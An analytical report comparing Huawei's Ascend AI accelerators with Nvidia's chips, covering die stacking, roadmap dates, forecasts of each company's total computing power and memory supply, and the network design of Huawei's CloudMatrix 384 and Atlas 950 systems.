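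Packages are more likely to fail in assembly as the number of parts grows. A 950DT has six parts, two logic dies and four memory stacks. If each part joins successfully 97% of the time, 83% of six-part packages are assembled successfully, but only 69% of twelve-part packages are, and each failure of the larger package wastes twice as much silicon and memory. Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of packaging experience, so this problem is easier for Huawei than lithography. But Nvidia's packages are growing too. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans packages with room for 5.5 times the area of the largest possible die in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028.

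Adding dies to a chip makes it stronger but doesn't get more computing power out of each wafer. A 960 with twice the silicon of a 950 uses twice as much of SMIC's output. Fewer, stronger chips are easier to connect and program, but to raise China's total computing power, Huawei needs more wafers, better yields, better designs or denser silicon.

### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to get around the density limit by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Designers split a block of circuitry between two layers so that parts that often exchange signals can sit one above the other. The factory makes each layer on an ordinary 7 nm-class process and joins the two by hybrid bonding, because the halves of a split circuit need more connections than would fit with solder bumps.

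Some signals can then take a short connection between layers instead of a long wire across the die. The slowest signal path limits a chip's clock speed, so shortening that path lets the clock run faster. Long wires also need buffers, small circuits that keep signals from slowing down. With shorter wires, Huawei can remove some buffers, which saves area and power.

Huawei is using LogicFolding first in its 2026 Kirin phone processor, where it folds only the most critical parts. It reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, 41% less power and a 13% higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the chip can't achieve the power saving and the higher clock speed at once. Huawei measured the power saving by comparing the new chip at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts with the previous one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. It measured the higher clock speed at 1.1 volts. The power a chip uses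 for switching is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so the lower settings alone would save about 39%. If performance is equal, as Huawei says, LogicFolding saves power mainly by letting the chip do the same work at a lower speed and voltage.

Huawei reports 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 Kirin and 238 million for the folded one. But Ahmad and Wagner's teardown gave 113 million for N+3, the process used in the 2025 chip, so Huawei probably counts differently. Scaling down the folded chip's figure in the same proportion gives about 174 million, still below the 224 million that TSMC's N3P achieves in a single layer.

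Huawei expects transistor density to rise by only about 5% a year until 2030, probably by folding more of each chip onto a second layer. It then expects a jump to 400 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, which it says is equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Two full layers at the 2025 density would hold at most 310 million, so the jump requires denser layers or a third one. Adding layers would make Huawei more dependent on the copper-filling machines that export controls restrict.

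Phone processors are a good place to start stacking dies because they are small. At Epoch AI's figure of 70% yield for a phone die, about half of two-die stacks would have two good dies. That share falls to about 12% for dies the size of the 950's and about 1% for 800-square-millimetre dies.

These percentages make LogicFolding look worse than it is, because each stack contains twice as much circuitry as a single die. Folding an existing die into two half-size layers would lose no more to defects than making it flat. But with a flat design, Huawei can divide the circuitry among several small dies, test each one and discard the bad ones before assembly. A folded circuit is harder to test before assembly because neither layer is complete by itself. Bonding failures add to the losses, and they also increase with the size of the die.

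Heat is the other obstacle. A phone processor uses perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend uses hundreds. Stacking two active layers roughly doubles the heat that has to escape through the same area, and heat from the layer farther from the cooler has to pass through the other layer.

Stacking logic also makes it harder to supply the chip with data. Memory and network connections normally sit around the edge of the die. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its edge, leaving less room for connections per unit of arithmetic. A second layer of logic adds arithmetic but no edge. Huawei proposes bonding memory directly above or below the logic, which would allow connections across the whole face of the die.

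The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) lists LogicFolding among the ways Huawei is narrowing the gap with Nvidia, but according to Epoch AI, the first Ascend chip to use it will be the 990, in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in its Feynman generation in 2028, on a process about twice as dense as SMIC's.

### The roadmap of September 2026

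Huawei's 2025 roadmap scheduled the whole Ascend 960 series for the fourth quarter of 2027 (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). On 17 September 2026, Huawei's David Wang announced that the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. The 960PR would follow in the third quarter, one quarter early (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*). Huawei will then release the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

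"Ready" probably doesn't mean that customers can buy the chip in bulk. The large systems built from the 960 come later. 李 puts the air-cooled version in the second quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled version in the third, while 董 puts each a quarter later. Large deliveries therefore look more likely from the middle of 2027 than at the start of the year. Peddie cautions that some of the announced figures still need a data sheet to support them.

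Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR will also have twice the FP4 speed previously expected. Its FP8 speed is still 2 PFLOPS, so Huawei has favoured FP4, as Nvidia did with the B300.

The 970 follows the same pattern. The 2025 plan called for 4 PFLOPS in FP8 and 8 in FP4, but ServerNews now lists 3.6 and 14, a tenth less in FP8 and three-quarters more in FP4. Its memory, 288 gigabytes at 14.4 terabytes per second, matches the earlier plan as Tom's Hardware described it.

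The 980 would double both arithmetic speeds again, to 7.2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 28 in FP4, with 384 gigabytes of memory at 38.4 terabytes per second. That memory speed is one of the roadmap's most ambitious targets. Epoch AI thinks even the 970 would need memory between HBM3E and HBM4, and Chinese makers were not yet producing the older HBM3 in volume in late 2026.

### What the new dates do to the forecasts

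McGuire and Epoch AI both forecast that Nvidia's best chip would be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, but they seem to have compared different chips. Epoch AI's figure of 17.5 equals Rubin's 35 PFLOPS in FP4 divided by the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS.

McGuire's figure fits a comparison between the Ascend 960 and Rubin Ultra, a larger chip that Nvidia had planned for late 2027. In March 2025, Nvidia rated a system of 144 Rubin Ultra packages at 5,000 PFLOPS in FP8 and 15,000 in FP4, or about 35 and 104 per package. That is about 17 times the 960's planned 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 26 times its planned 4 PFLOPS in FP4. McGuire gave ChinaTalk the figure of 26, so his two forecasts probably differ only because one uses FP8 and the other FP4.

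Both versions of the 17-fold forecast now look too high. The 960DT's earlier release date halves Epoch AI's figure, to about 9. McGuire had already counted the 960, so the new date barely changes his forecast, but expectations for Rubin Ultra have fallen. Epoch AI cites reports that Rubin Ultra's denser systems have been delayed to 2028, and expects the chip to be only slightly faster than Rubin. If Rubin is still Nvidia's best chip in 2027, it will be about 9 times as fast as the 960DT in both FP8 and FP4.

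Once the 960PR arrives, the FP4 gap would fall to a factor of about 4.4, but the FP8 gap would not change. Rubin's memory would be 2.3 times as fast as the 960DT's, well below the four- to eightfold lead McGuire had expected.

A ninefold gap is still wider than today's gap between the B300 and the 950, so Nvidia's lead in arithmetic speed will grow in early 2027 even if Huawei keeps to its new schedule.

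Epoch AI's other forecast, that Huawei will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, holds up better. It can be checked by finding the Nvidia chip closest to each planned Ascend:

| Ascend chip | Measure | Closest Nvidia chip | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960DT, early 2027 | FP8: 2 PFLOPS | H100, 2022: 1.98 | More than 4 years |
| 960DT, early 2027 | Memory speed: 9.6 TB/s | B300, 2025: 8 | A year and a half |
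| 960PR, third quarter of 2027 | FP4: 8 PFLOPS | B200, late 2024: about 9 | Nearly 3 years |
| 970, 2028 | FP8: 3.6 PFLOPS | B200, late 2024: 4.5 | About 4 years |
| 970, 2028 | FP4: 14 PFLOPS | B300, 2025: 13.5 | About 3 years |
| 980, 2029 | FP4: 28 PFLOPS | Rubin, 2026: 35 | About 3 years |

In three of these rows the Ascend is still somewhat slower than the older Nvidia chip, so the true lag is a little longer. For arithmetic, the lag of three to four years still holds under the new roadmap, with FP4 near three years and FP8 at four years or more. Huawei comes much closer only in memory speed, and that depends on HBM it may not be able to get.

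The performance ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips could shrink in 2028, even if Huawei remains just as many years behind. Epoch AI assumes 38 PFLOPS in FP4 for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which is only 2.7 times the Ascend 970's new figure. But any narrowing may be brief, because Nvidia's Feynman is due the same year. Epoch AI estimates that two stacked layers of TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process would give Feynman nearly four times as many transistors per square millimetre of footprint as an Ascend on N+4.

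An earlier 960DT also won't necessarily give Huawei more computing power. Each 960DT has three times the memory of a 96-gigabyte 950DT but only twice the arithmetic speed, so it provides a third less arithmetic speed per gigabyte of scarce HBM.

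## Total computing power produced

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in 2026. The figure in the table comes from multiplying the estimated number of each chip by its rated speed relative to an H100.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.5 | 160,000 |
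| 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| All | 1.5 million | 0.59 on average | About 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, with computing power equal to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would provide just under 4% as much computing power in total. Nvidia would make 3.9 times as many chips, and its average chip would be 6.6 times as powerful, for a combined difference of about 26 times.

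About 44% of Huawei's total computing power depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The chips with Chinese memory of any kind provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. Those with Chinese HBM provide 120,000, or 0.5%.

To match Nvidia with Ascend 950s alone, Huawei would need about 46 million of them. At a 35% die yield and with a fifth of packages lost, that would take about 190,000 wafers a month, three times what Patel and colleagues think SMIC's advanced lines can process in 2026. If all 46 million were 96-gigabyte 950DTs, they would hold 4.4 billion gigabytes of HBM. That is more than the whole world makes. A TrendForce forecast cited in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) puts global HBM shipments in 2026 at about 3.75 billion gigabytes. (IFP is the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.)

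Nvidia's total is also uncertain because it depends on how many Rubin chips ship before the end of the year. A B300 is worth 2.3 H100s by FP8 speed, and a Rubin is worth 8.8. If those two chips make up nearly all of Nvidia's output, its average of 3.9 H100s per chip implies roughly one Rubin for every three B300s. If Nvidia made only B300s, its total would fall to the equivalent of 13.4 million H100s and Huawei's share would rise to 6.6%, slightly above Epoch AI's upper extreme of 6%.

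The choice of measure matters about as much. With the same chip counts, and one Rubin for every three B300s, Huawei's share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be:

| Measure | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|
| FP16 arithmetic | 5.5% |
| FP8 arithmetic | 3.1% |
| FP4 arithmetic | 2.2% |
| Memory speed | 5.7% |

The FP8 share is below 4% because the 910C has no FP8 circuits, so it counts as only 0.4 of an H100 in FP8 instead of 0.8. The FP16 share may be the fairest for training, since IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) says that developers still trained most models in 16-bit formats in 2025. The same report estimates that, if no American chips reach China, the United States would gain 21 times as much FP8 computing power as China from chips made in 2026, and 49 times as much in FP4.

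### The main models

McGuire's model, published in December 2025, multiplies assumed chip numbers by TPP, the measure used in US export rules. Huawei makes twice as many chips in the model's high case as in its median case. The table converts both cases to H100-equivalents. Nvidia's total of 33 million is implied by the 4% share in the high case.

| Assumption or result for 2026 | McGuire, median | McGuire, high | Epoch AI |
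|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Of which 910Cs | 500,000 | 1 million | 430,000 |
| Huawei's H100-equivalents | 650,000 | 1.3 million | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's chips | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Nvidia's H100-equivalents | About 33 million | About 33 million | 23 million |
| Huawei's share | About 2% | About 4% | Just under 4% |

The high case and Epoch AI arrive at nearly the same share. McGuire's estimate of Huawei's chip production is higher than Epoch AI's, but so is his estimate of Nvidia's, and he measures computing power in TPP, which counts the extra FP4 speed of Nvidia's chips. In TPP, a B300 equals 3.8 H100s instead of 2.3.

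In the high case, Huawei's share falls from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even though its computing power triples. In the median case, the share falls from below 3% to 1%. McGuire assumes that Nvidia makes 50% more chips each year, and that each new model makes up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second. Nvidia's growth therefore comes more from stronger chips than from a larger number of chips.

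The 2027 estimate looks too high for both Nvidia and Huawei. A 2% share implies Nvidia makes about 100 million H100-equivalents that year, a level Epoch AI expects it to approach only in 2028. In the high case, Huawei makes four million 950s, but Chinese HBM may be enough for fewer than a million 950DTs in 2027. The rest would need slower memory or foreign HBM.

Epoch AI's forecast to 2028 estimates chip output from memory supply and counts only the Ascend chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. It assumes Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028. Huawei's forecast output rises to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of the model's uncertainty ranges, Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei.

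That forecast for Huawei depends on better memory yields. Epoch AI's 2026 figures imply that CXMT gets 14 good stacks from each wafer. If that yield were the same in 2028, Huawei would have enough HBM for only about 500,000 960DTs, each roughly equivalent to an H100. CXMT would have to roughly double its yield to support a million chips.

IFP expected Huawei to produce 1–2% as much computing power in 2026 as all American chip designers. It put Huawei's output at 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents and the American total at 6.89 million B300-equivalents (26.1 million H100-equivalents). To get the American total, it estimated Nvidia's output from revenue and the growth of its installed stock of chips, then divided by 0.63, Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity.

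Huawei has since done better than IFP expected. The low end of the range comes from SemiAnalysis and the high end from Bloomberg, and neither figure included 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents would be 3.4% of the same American total.

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, averaged estimates from the same two sources. It projected that China would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, and said the number could be much higher if China solved its HBM shortage. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100. Huawei made about 340,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of the year if IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei chips is right and their average computing power matched that of Epoch AI's mix.

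McGuire, IFP and CNAS argue for keeping export controls on AI chips, and a low estimate of Huawei's output helps their case. If China can make few chips of its own, American sales would add to its supply without replacing much domestic production. Feith (2026) used McGuire's and IFP's analyses to argue for tighter controls in his testimony to the US Senate, *AI and the American Dream*. He repeated the 1–2% estimate in June 2026, when Huawei had been making the 950PR for months. Epoch AI blames the controls for much of Huawei's disadvantage but does not argue for them in its report, and it estimates a higher share for Huawei in 2026 than IFP does.

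All four estimates use figures from SemiAnalysis, so they are not fully independent. An error in its figures on Chinese memory would skew several of the estimates in the same direction.

### Memory and computing power per gigabyte

Epoch AI divides the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei limited to Chinese HBM into two main parts: how much more usable HBM Nvidia has after manufacturing losses, and how much more computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte.

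| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total computing power | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

China's HBM production is starting from almost nothing, so the memory gap can shrink quickly. But most of that gain does not carry over to computing power, because Nvidia is increasing its chips' speed much faster than their memory. A B300 can perform about 16 trillion FP8 operations per second for each gigabyte of HBM, and a Rubin about 61. Huawei's ratio is falling, from about 10 in the 96-gigabyte 950DT to 7 in the 960DT.

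If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia, it would produce 37% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 (1 ÷ 2.7), but only 11% as much in 2028 (1 ÷ 9). More memory would still let Huawei make more chips in 2028, but memory alone could no longer bring its output close to Nvidia's.

Huawei could put less memory beside each logic die. A 960DT with 144 gigabytes instead of 288 would have twice the computing power per gigabyte, though it would be worse at running large models and handling long conversations. Epoch AI points out that this would require more logic dies for the same amount of memory, so SMIC's wafer output could become the limit. SMIC could probably supply some extra dies at first. Patel and colleagues calculate that it could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, although Huawei's phones and other Chinese chip designers need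 some of those wafers.

### Assumptions that favour Huawei

Epoch AI tests what would happen if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories. Huawei would then have about as much usable HBM as Nvidia, but its output would rise to only roughly 11 million H100-equivalents, about 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI calls smuggling on this scale implausible. About 2.7 billion gigabytes would be needed, roughly 70% of what the world was due to ship in 2026. That would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and far more at grey-market prices. Logic dies could also run short. Making 11 million H100-equivalents would take about 90,000 wafers a month, assuming dies like the 950's and a 35% yield. Patel and colleagues expect all of SMIC's advanced lines together to produce 80,000 a month in 2027.

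A rapid expansion of China's own memory industry is more believable but would take longer. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. If Nvidia doubled its output between 2028 and 2030, Huawei's share would be only 6–9%.

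The 2030 scenario assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with 16 PFLOPS in FP4 and presumably half that in FP8. The newer roadmap lists 7.2 PFLOPS in FP8 for the chip, which lowers the estimate to about 11–16 million. But it also lists 28 PFLOPS in FP4, which would raise an FP4-based estimate by three-quarters.

Huawei also compares better with Nvidia when measured by memory speed, especially later in the decade. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts Huawei's total memory speed at 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. In 2026, Huawei's Ascend chips have slightly more memory speed per gigabyte than Nvidia's. By 2028, Nvidia's chips have 2.9 times as much per gigabyte, so Huawei's gain comes entirely from higher HBM production.

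Adding the other Chinese chip designers raises the 2026 total to between 1.1 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The lower number follows from Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei provides 80% of China's domestic AI computing power. The higher one uses an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, cited by IFP, that the others together add half as much computing power as Huawei. China as a whole would produce 5–6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

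A comparison of countries should also include the chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design. McGuire estimates that Google's AI chips in 2025 had 34% as much computing power as Nvidia's. JPMorgan expects custom chips, which cloud companies design for their own use, to make up about 41% of all AI accelerators shipped in 2026, according to 李's *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU*. 钛媒体's *摩根大通：2027年定制AI芯片出货量占比或超越GPU* reports that JPMorgan forecasts 9.5 million Google chips alone for 2027. That is more than six times the total number of Ascends expected in 2026.

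If Nvidia accounts for 63% of American computing power, as IFP assumes, the American total in 2026 is about 37 million H100-equivalents. All Chinese designers together would produce 3.0–3.6% as much, slightly below the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's.

### Forecasts from banks

Some banks are much more optimistic about Chinese production. Bernstein expects Chinese companies to supply $91 billion of AI chips in 2028, up from $16 billion in 2025, according to Aigazine. That would exceed the $88 billion of chips it expects Chinese customers to want in 2028. JPMorgan expects shipments of Chinese chips to grow from about 1 million in 2025 to 5 million in 2028, according to ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million*.

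The two forecasts are consistent if the average price is about $18,000 per chip. If each of the 5 million chips were as fast in FP8 as a 960DT, which is about equal to an H100, China would make 5 million H100-equivalents in 2028. That is five times Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei with Chinese HBM, partly because Epoch AI's forecast leaves out other designers and chips with slower memory. It is still only about 5% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make.

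China could stay far behind even if supply exceeds demand, as Bernstein claims it will. Demand of $88 billion is less than 6% of the $1.54 trillion that JPMorgan expects cloud companies worldwide to invest in 2028, though their investment also covers buildings and other equipment. Higher prices would also increase the value of Chinese supply without adding computing power.

Bernstein's forecast is ambitious about timing. It has supply barely rising in 2026, to $19 billion, then doubling in 2027 and more than doubling again in 2028, according to a summary posted by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. TrendForce is more cautious. Although it expects shipments of Chinese high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, its *2026 China AI Chip Industry* says the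 gap between supply and demand is widening because access to advanced logic, HBM and packaging remains severely constrained.

The most dramatic forecast is probably a misunderstanding. ProPakistani reports that an expert hosted by Deutsche Bank expects 5 million "domestic" chips in 2026, up from 4 million in 2025. But 4 million was the size of China's whole market in 2025, including Nvidia's chips, and the expert put the domestic share at around 40%. According to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), IDC expects the market to grow by 19% in 2026, which would bring it to about 4.8 million chips. The 5 million therefore almost certainly includes foreign chips.

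### Where the models could be wrong

The forecast of about 1% in 2028 could be too low because Huawei may keep making chips with slow memory. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the roadmap it used. But the 960PR in the newer roadmap has exactly the same ratio of memory speed to capacity as the 950PR, so both chips probably use the same kind of memory. Every million 960PRs would add about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole forecast for Chinese HBM in 2028. A teardown of the 960PR would show which memory it uses.

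Chinese HBM could also improve faster or more slowly than expected. If CXMT's yields rise quickly, Chinese stacks should appear in teardowns of the 950DT, and the chip's price should fall. If the 950DT stays scarce through 2027, even 1% in 2028 may be too optimistic. IFP's forecast assumes that the United States and its allies keep and strengthen their controls on chipmaking equipment, so a change in policy could matter more than the pace of HBM progress.

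The largest uncertainty about Nvidia's production in 2028 is how much memory Rubin Ultra will have. Early reports said a terabyte, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes and a speed only slightly above Rubin's. If Rubin Ultra instead had a terabyte and twice Rubin's speed, Nvidia could produce only about half as much computing power from the same amount of HBM, and Huawei's share would double to about 2%. Nvidia's final specifications will settle this well before 2028.

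Huawei would produce far less computing power than Nvidia in 2026 even if the estimates for both companies were off by a lot. If Huawei made twice as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates and Nvidia shipped no Rubin chips, Huawei's output would be about 13% of Nvidia's.

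## Linking thousands of Ascend chips into one system

Linking chips together lets one job draw on the memory of hundreds of them. It can also raise utilisation, because chips that exchange data quickly spend less time waiting, but it doesn't make any individual chip faster. According to Epoch AI, large systems are arguably where Huawei is most competitive with Nvidia.

### Why chips have to exchange data

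The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across many chips. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every layer. The chips work on the same text at the same time and have to add up their partial results before any can go on. Sequence parallelism divides a long text among the chips, which then have to exchange some of their results. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and different training text, so the groups only have to combine their corrections to the weights once per training step.

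These methods produce very different amounts of traffic. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed the training of a 2-trillion-parameter model in *UB-Mesh*, a Huawei paper on network design. Tensor parallelism accounted for 53% of the traffic, sequence parallelism for 44% and data parallelism for only 1.3%. Tensor parallelism usually runs among 8 to 64 neighbouring chips, so a network can have fast links between neighbours and slower ones over long distances without losing much speed.

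This is why large clusters have two kinds of network, a fast one inside each scale-up domain and a slower one between domains. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, which is one domain, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others and 100 to chips outside the rack. In Huawei's 384-chip system, each chip can send about 400 gigabytes per second inside the domain and 50 outside it, according to Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. In both companies' systems, sending the same amount of data therefore takes eight or nine times as long when it leaves the domain.

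### The CloudMatrix 384

Huawei launched its 384-chip system in March 2025 as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. CloudMatrix 384 is strictly the name of a cloud service that runs on the system, but most writers use the name for the hardware too.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system's parts fit together. The basic unit is a node with eight Ascend 910Cs, four ordinary processors (CPUs) and seven switch chips. Twelve racks hold 48 of these nodes, and four more racks hold a second tier of 112 switches. Each second-tier switch has 48 ports, one for every node. A message from one node to another passes through a switch in its own node, a second-tier switch and a switch in the destination node.

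The network is non-blocking, meaning the links leaving each node can carry everything its processors can send, so all 384 chips can transmit at full speed at once. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between nodes than within a node, and that sending data between nodes adds less than a microsecond of delay.

Huawei's connection protocol, UnifiedBus, puts CPUs and their memory on the same fast network as the Ascend chips, so an Ascend can quickly fetch a stored KV cache from any node. Conventional systems use separate protocols for CPUs, for chips within a server and for links between servers. Data typically moves between nodes in conventional clusters at only about 25 gigabytes per second, according to Zuo and colleagues.

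High-speed copper cables can connect at most two cabinets, according to Xu, so a 16-rack system needs optical links. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 optical transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back, or 18 per chip. They rate each transceiver at 400 gigabits per second, while Tom's Hardware gives 800. The lower rating fits better with the 2,800 gigabits per second that Tom's Hardware lists for each chip. Seven 400-gigabit links would provide that speed and, with a transceiver at each end, would use 14 of the 18 transceivers per chip. The other four would be available for traffic that leaves the system.

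### Comparison with Nvidia's 72-chip rack

Tom's Hardware compares the CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The last column gives the figures per chip.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei's system relative to Nvidia's | One 910C relative to one Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 times | |
| BF16 arithmetic | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS | 1.7 times | 31% |
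| Memory | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 times | 67% |
| Memory speed | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 times | 40% |
| Total scale-up bandwidth | 65 TB/s | 134 TB/s | 2.1 times | 39% |

Huawei's system is ahead in every row of the table, although its individual chip is behind in every row. The system also takes up 16 racks instead of one and draws about four times the power. Five Nvidia racks would have 360 chips, slightly fewer than a CloudMatrix, but would provide 900 PFLOPS, three times as much. They would lack only a fast network between the racks.

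For the same reason, linking chips into these systems doesn't add to China's total rated computing power. A thousand of the systems contain 384,000 chips rated at a total of 300,000 PFLOPS, the same as those chips would have in ordinary eight-chip servers. Matching that total would take 120,000 of the Nvidia chips in the table. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips of all kinds in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, or about 120,000 every ten days.

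Linking chips can still add useful computing power if it raises utilisation. Huawei says that in its simulations, a 100,000-chip cluster built from systems of roughly 4,000 chips had 2.75 times the utilisation of one built from eight-chip servers, according to 杨. That result supports using larger systems over small servers, but gives little indication of how Huawei compares with Nvidia, whose domains already hold 72 much stronger chips.

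### The layered network of the Atlas 950

A non-blocking network becomes very expensive as a system grows. Liao and colleagues estimate that it would account for 67% of a large system's hardware cost. Their alternative, UB-Mesh, cuts the network's share to 20% by replacing most switches with direct links between chips.

Epoch AI says the Atlas 950, Huawei's system for the Ascend 950DT, uses this design. It has several layers:

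- Eight chips share a board, and eight boards share a rack. Each chip has a direct link to the seven others on its board and to the chip in the same position on each of the other seven boards. This takes 448 links per rack, whereas joining every pair of chips would take 2,016. Any chip can still reach any other in two steps, because chips can pass messages along.
- Sixteen racks form a pod of 1,024 chips. They make up a four-by-four grid, and each rack has direct links to the three others in its row and the three in its column.
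- Large switches join eight pods into a system of 8,192 chips.

In Liao and colleagues' simulations, direct links within racks gave 93–96% of the training speed of a non-blocking network. Using direct links between racks reduced training speed by less than 1% on the models tested. The simulations used Huawei's own software, which its engineers checked against prototype hardware, and the results depend on keeping heavy traffic local.

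Huawei advertises 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth for each Ascend 950, or 1 terabyte per second in each direction. In the CloudMatrix, a chip can always send data to any other chip at its full rate. In the Atlas 950, according to Epoch AI, 1 terabyte per second is only the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Links further along may be narrower or congested. Xu's figure of 16.3 petabytes per second for the whole system adds no information, since it is just 8,192 chips multiplied by 2 terabytes per second.

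The port layout in the UB-Mesh paper gives an idea of how quickly the rate could fall. Each chip there has 72 lanes (individual connections), of which 16 serve traffic leaving the rack. If the Atlas 950 divides its bandwidth in the same way, each chip would have these rates when all 64 chips in its rack are sending:

| Traffic | Lanes per chip | Rate per chip in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 72 | 1,000 GB/s |
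| To all other racks | 16 | About 220 GB/s |
| To one rack in the same row or column, by the direct link | 2 | About 28 GB/s |
| To other pods | At most 4 | At most 56 GB/s |

Chips can send more than 28 gigabytes per second to a particular rack by routing some of the data through other racks. By these figures, the Atlas 950 would have about twice as much bandwidth between racks as Nvidia's 100 gigabytes per second, but perhaps only half as much between pods. The real product may divide its lanes differently. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish the rate between pairs of chips or between two halves of the system, both of which a buyer would need.

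### A model split into many experts

Mixture-of-experts models suit large domains. Each layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer weights to read, which helps when memory is slow. But every token then has to travel to its experts and back in every layer.

Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them. For decode, they used 160 Ascend 910Cs, which have 320 logic dies in total. Each of the 256 experts had its own die. Another 32 dies held copies of a shared expert that every token uses, and the last 32 held spare copies of busy experts. DeepSeek's own setup used 144 Nvidia H800s, each with two of the selectable experts and one shared expert.

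A rough calculation shows why the fast network matters. In Zuo and colleagues' setup, each die handles up to 96 tokens at a time. It sends each token to eight experts in 7.5-kilobyte messages, and the results come back in 14-kilobyte messages. With 96 tokens, that comes to about 16.5 megabytes per die for each layer. Each die has half of the chip's 400 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, which could move this data in 0.08 milliseconds. The slower network outside the domain would take 0.66 milliseconds. DeepSeek-R1 has 58 such layers, so each new token would need about 5 milliseconds of communication inside the domain or 38 outside it. Zuo and colleagues aimed to produce a token in under 50 milliseconds, so communication over the slower network would take up most of that time.

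With the lane split above, the exchange would take about as long on an Atlas 950 as on the older system, even though each chip has two and a half times the rated bandwidth of the older chips. The 160 chips would fill two and a half racks, so more than half of the messages would have to leave their rack at the lower rate.

The delay before each message also matters. At 200 gigabytes per second, 7.5 kilobytes takes 0.04 microseconds to send, while a round trip across the network takes a few microseconds. Epoch AI makes a similar argument, but cites a Huawei figure that 96% of the messages are two bytes. That figure can't describe the token data, though it might include the small signals sent to a chip when its data has arrived.

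The example also suggests that linking more chips helps only up to a point. One copy of DeepSeek-R1 fills 160 chips at one expert per die, so a system of 8,192 could run 51 copies. Those copies would need to exchange little data with each other. A 384-chip domain is big enough for decode with this model, and much larger domains would help mainly with training and with models that have many more experts.

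### Announced and delivered sizes

Huawei's newer systems have so far turned out much smaller than it first announced.

| System | Announced in September 2025 | Shown or presented in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets; 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8; due in the fourth quarter of 2026 | July: 1,024 chips in 20 cabinets; 1,000 PFLOPS |
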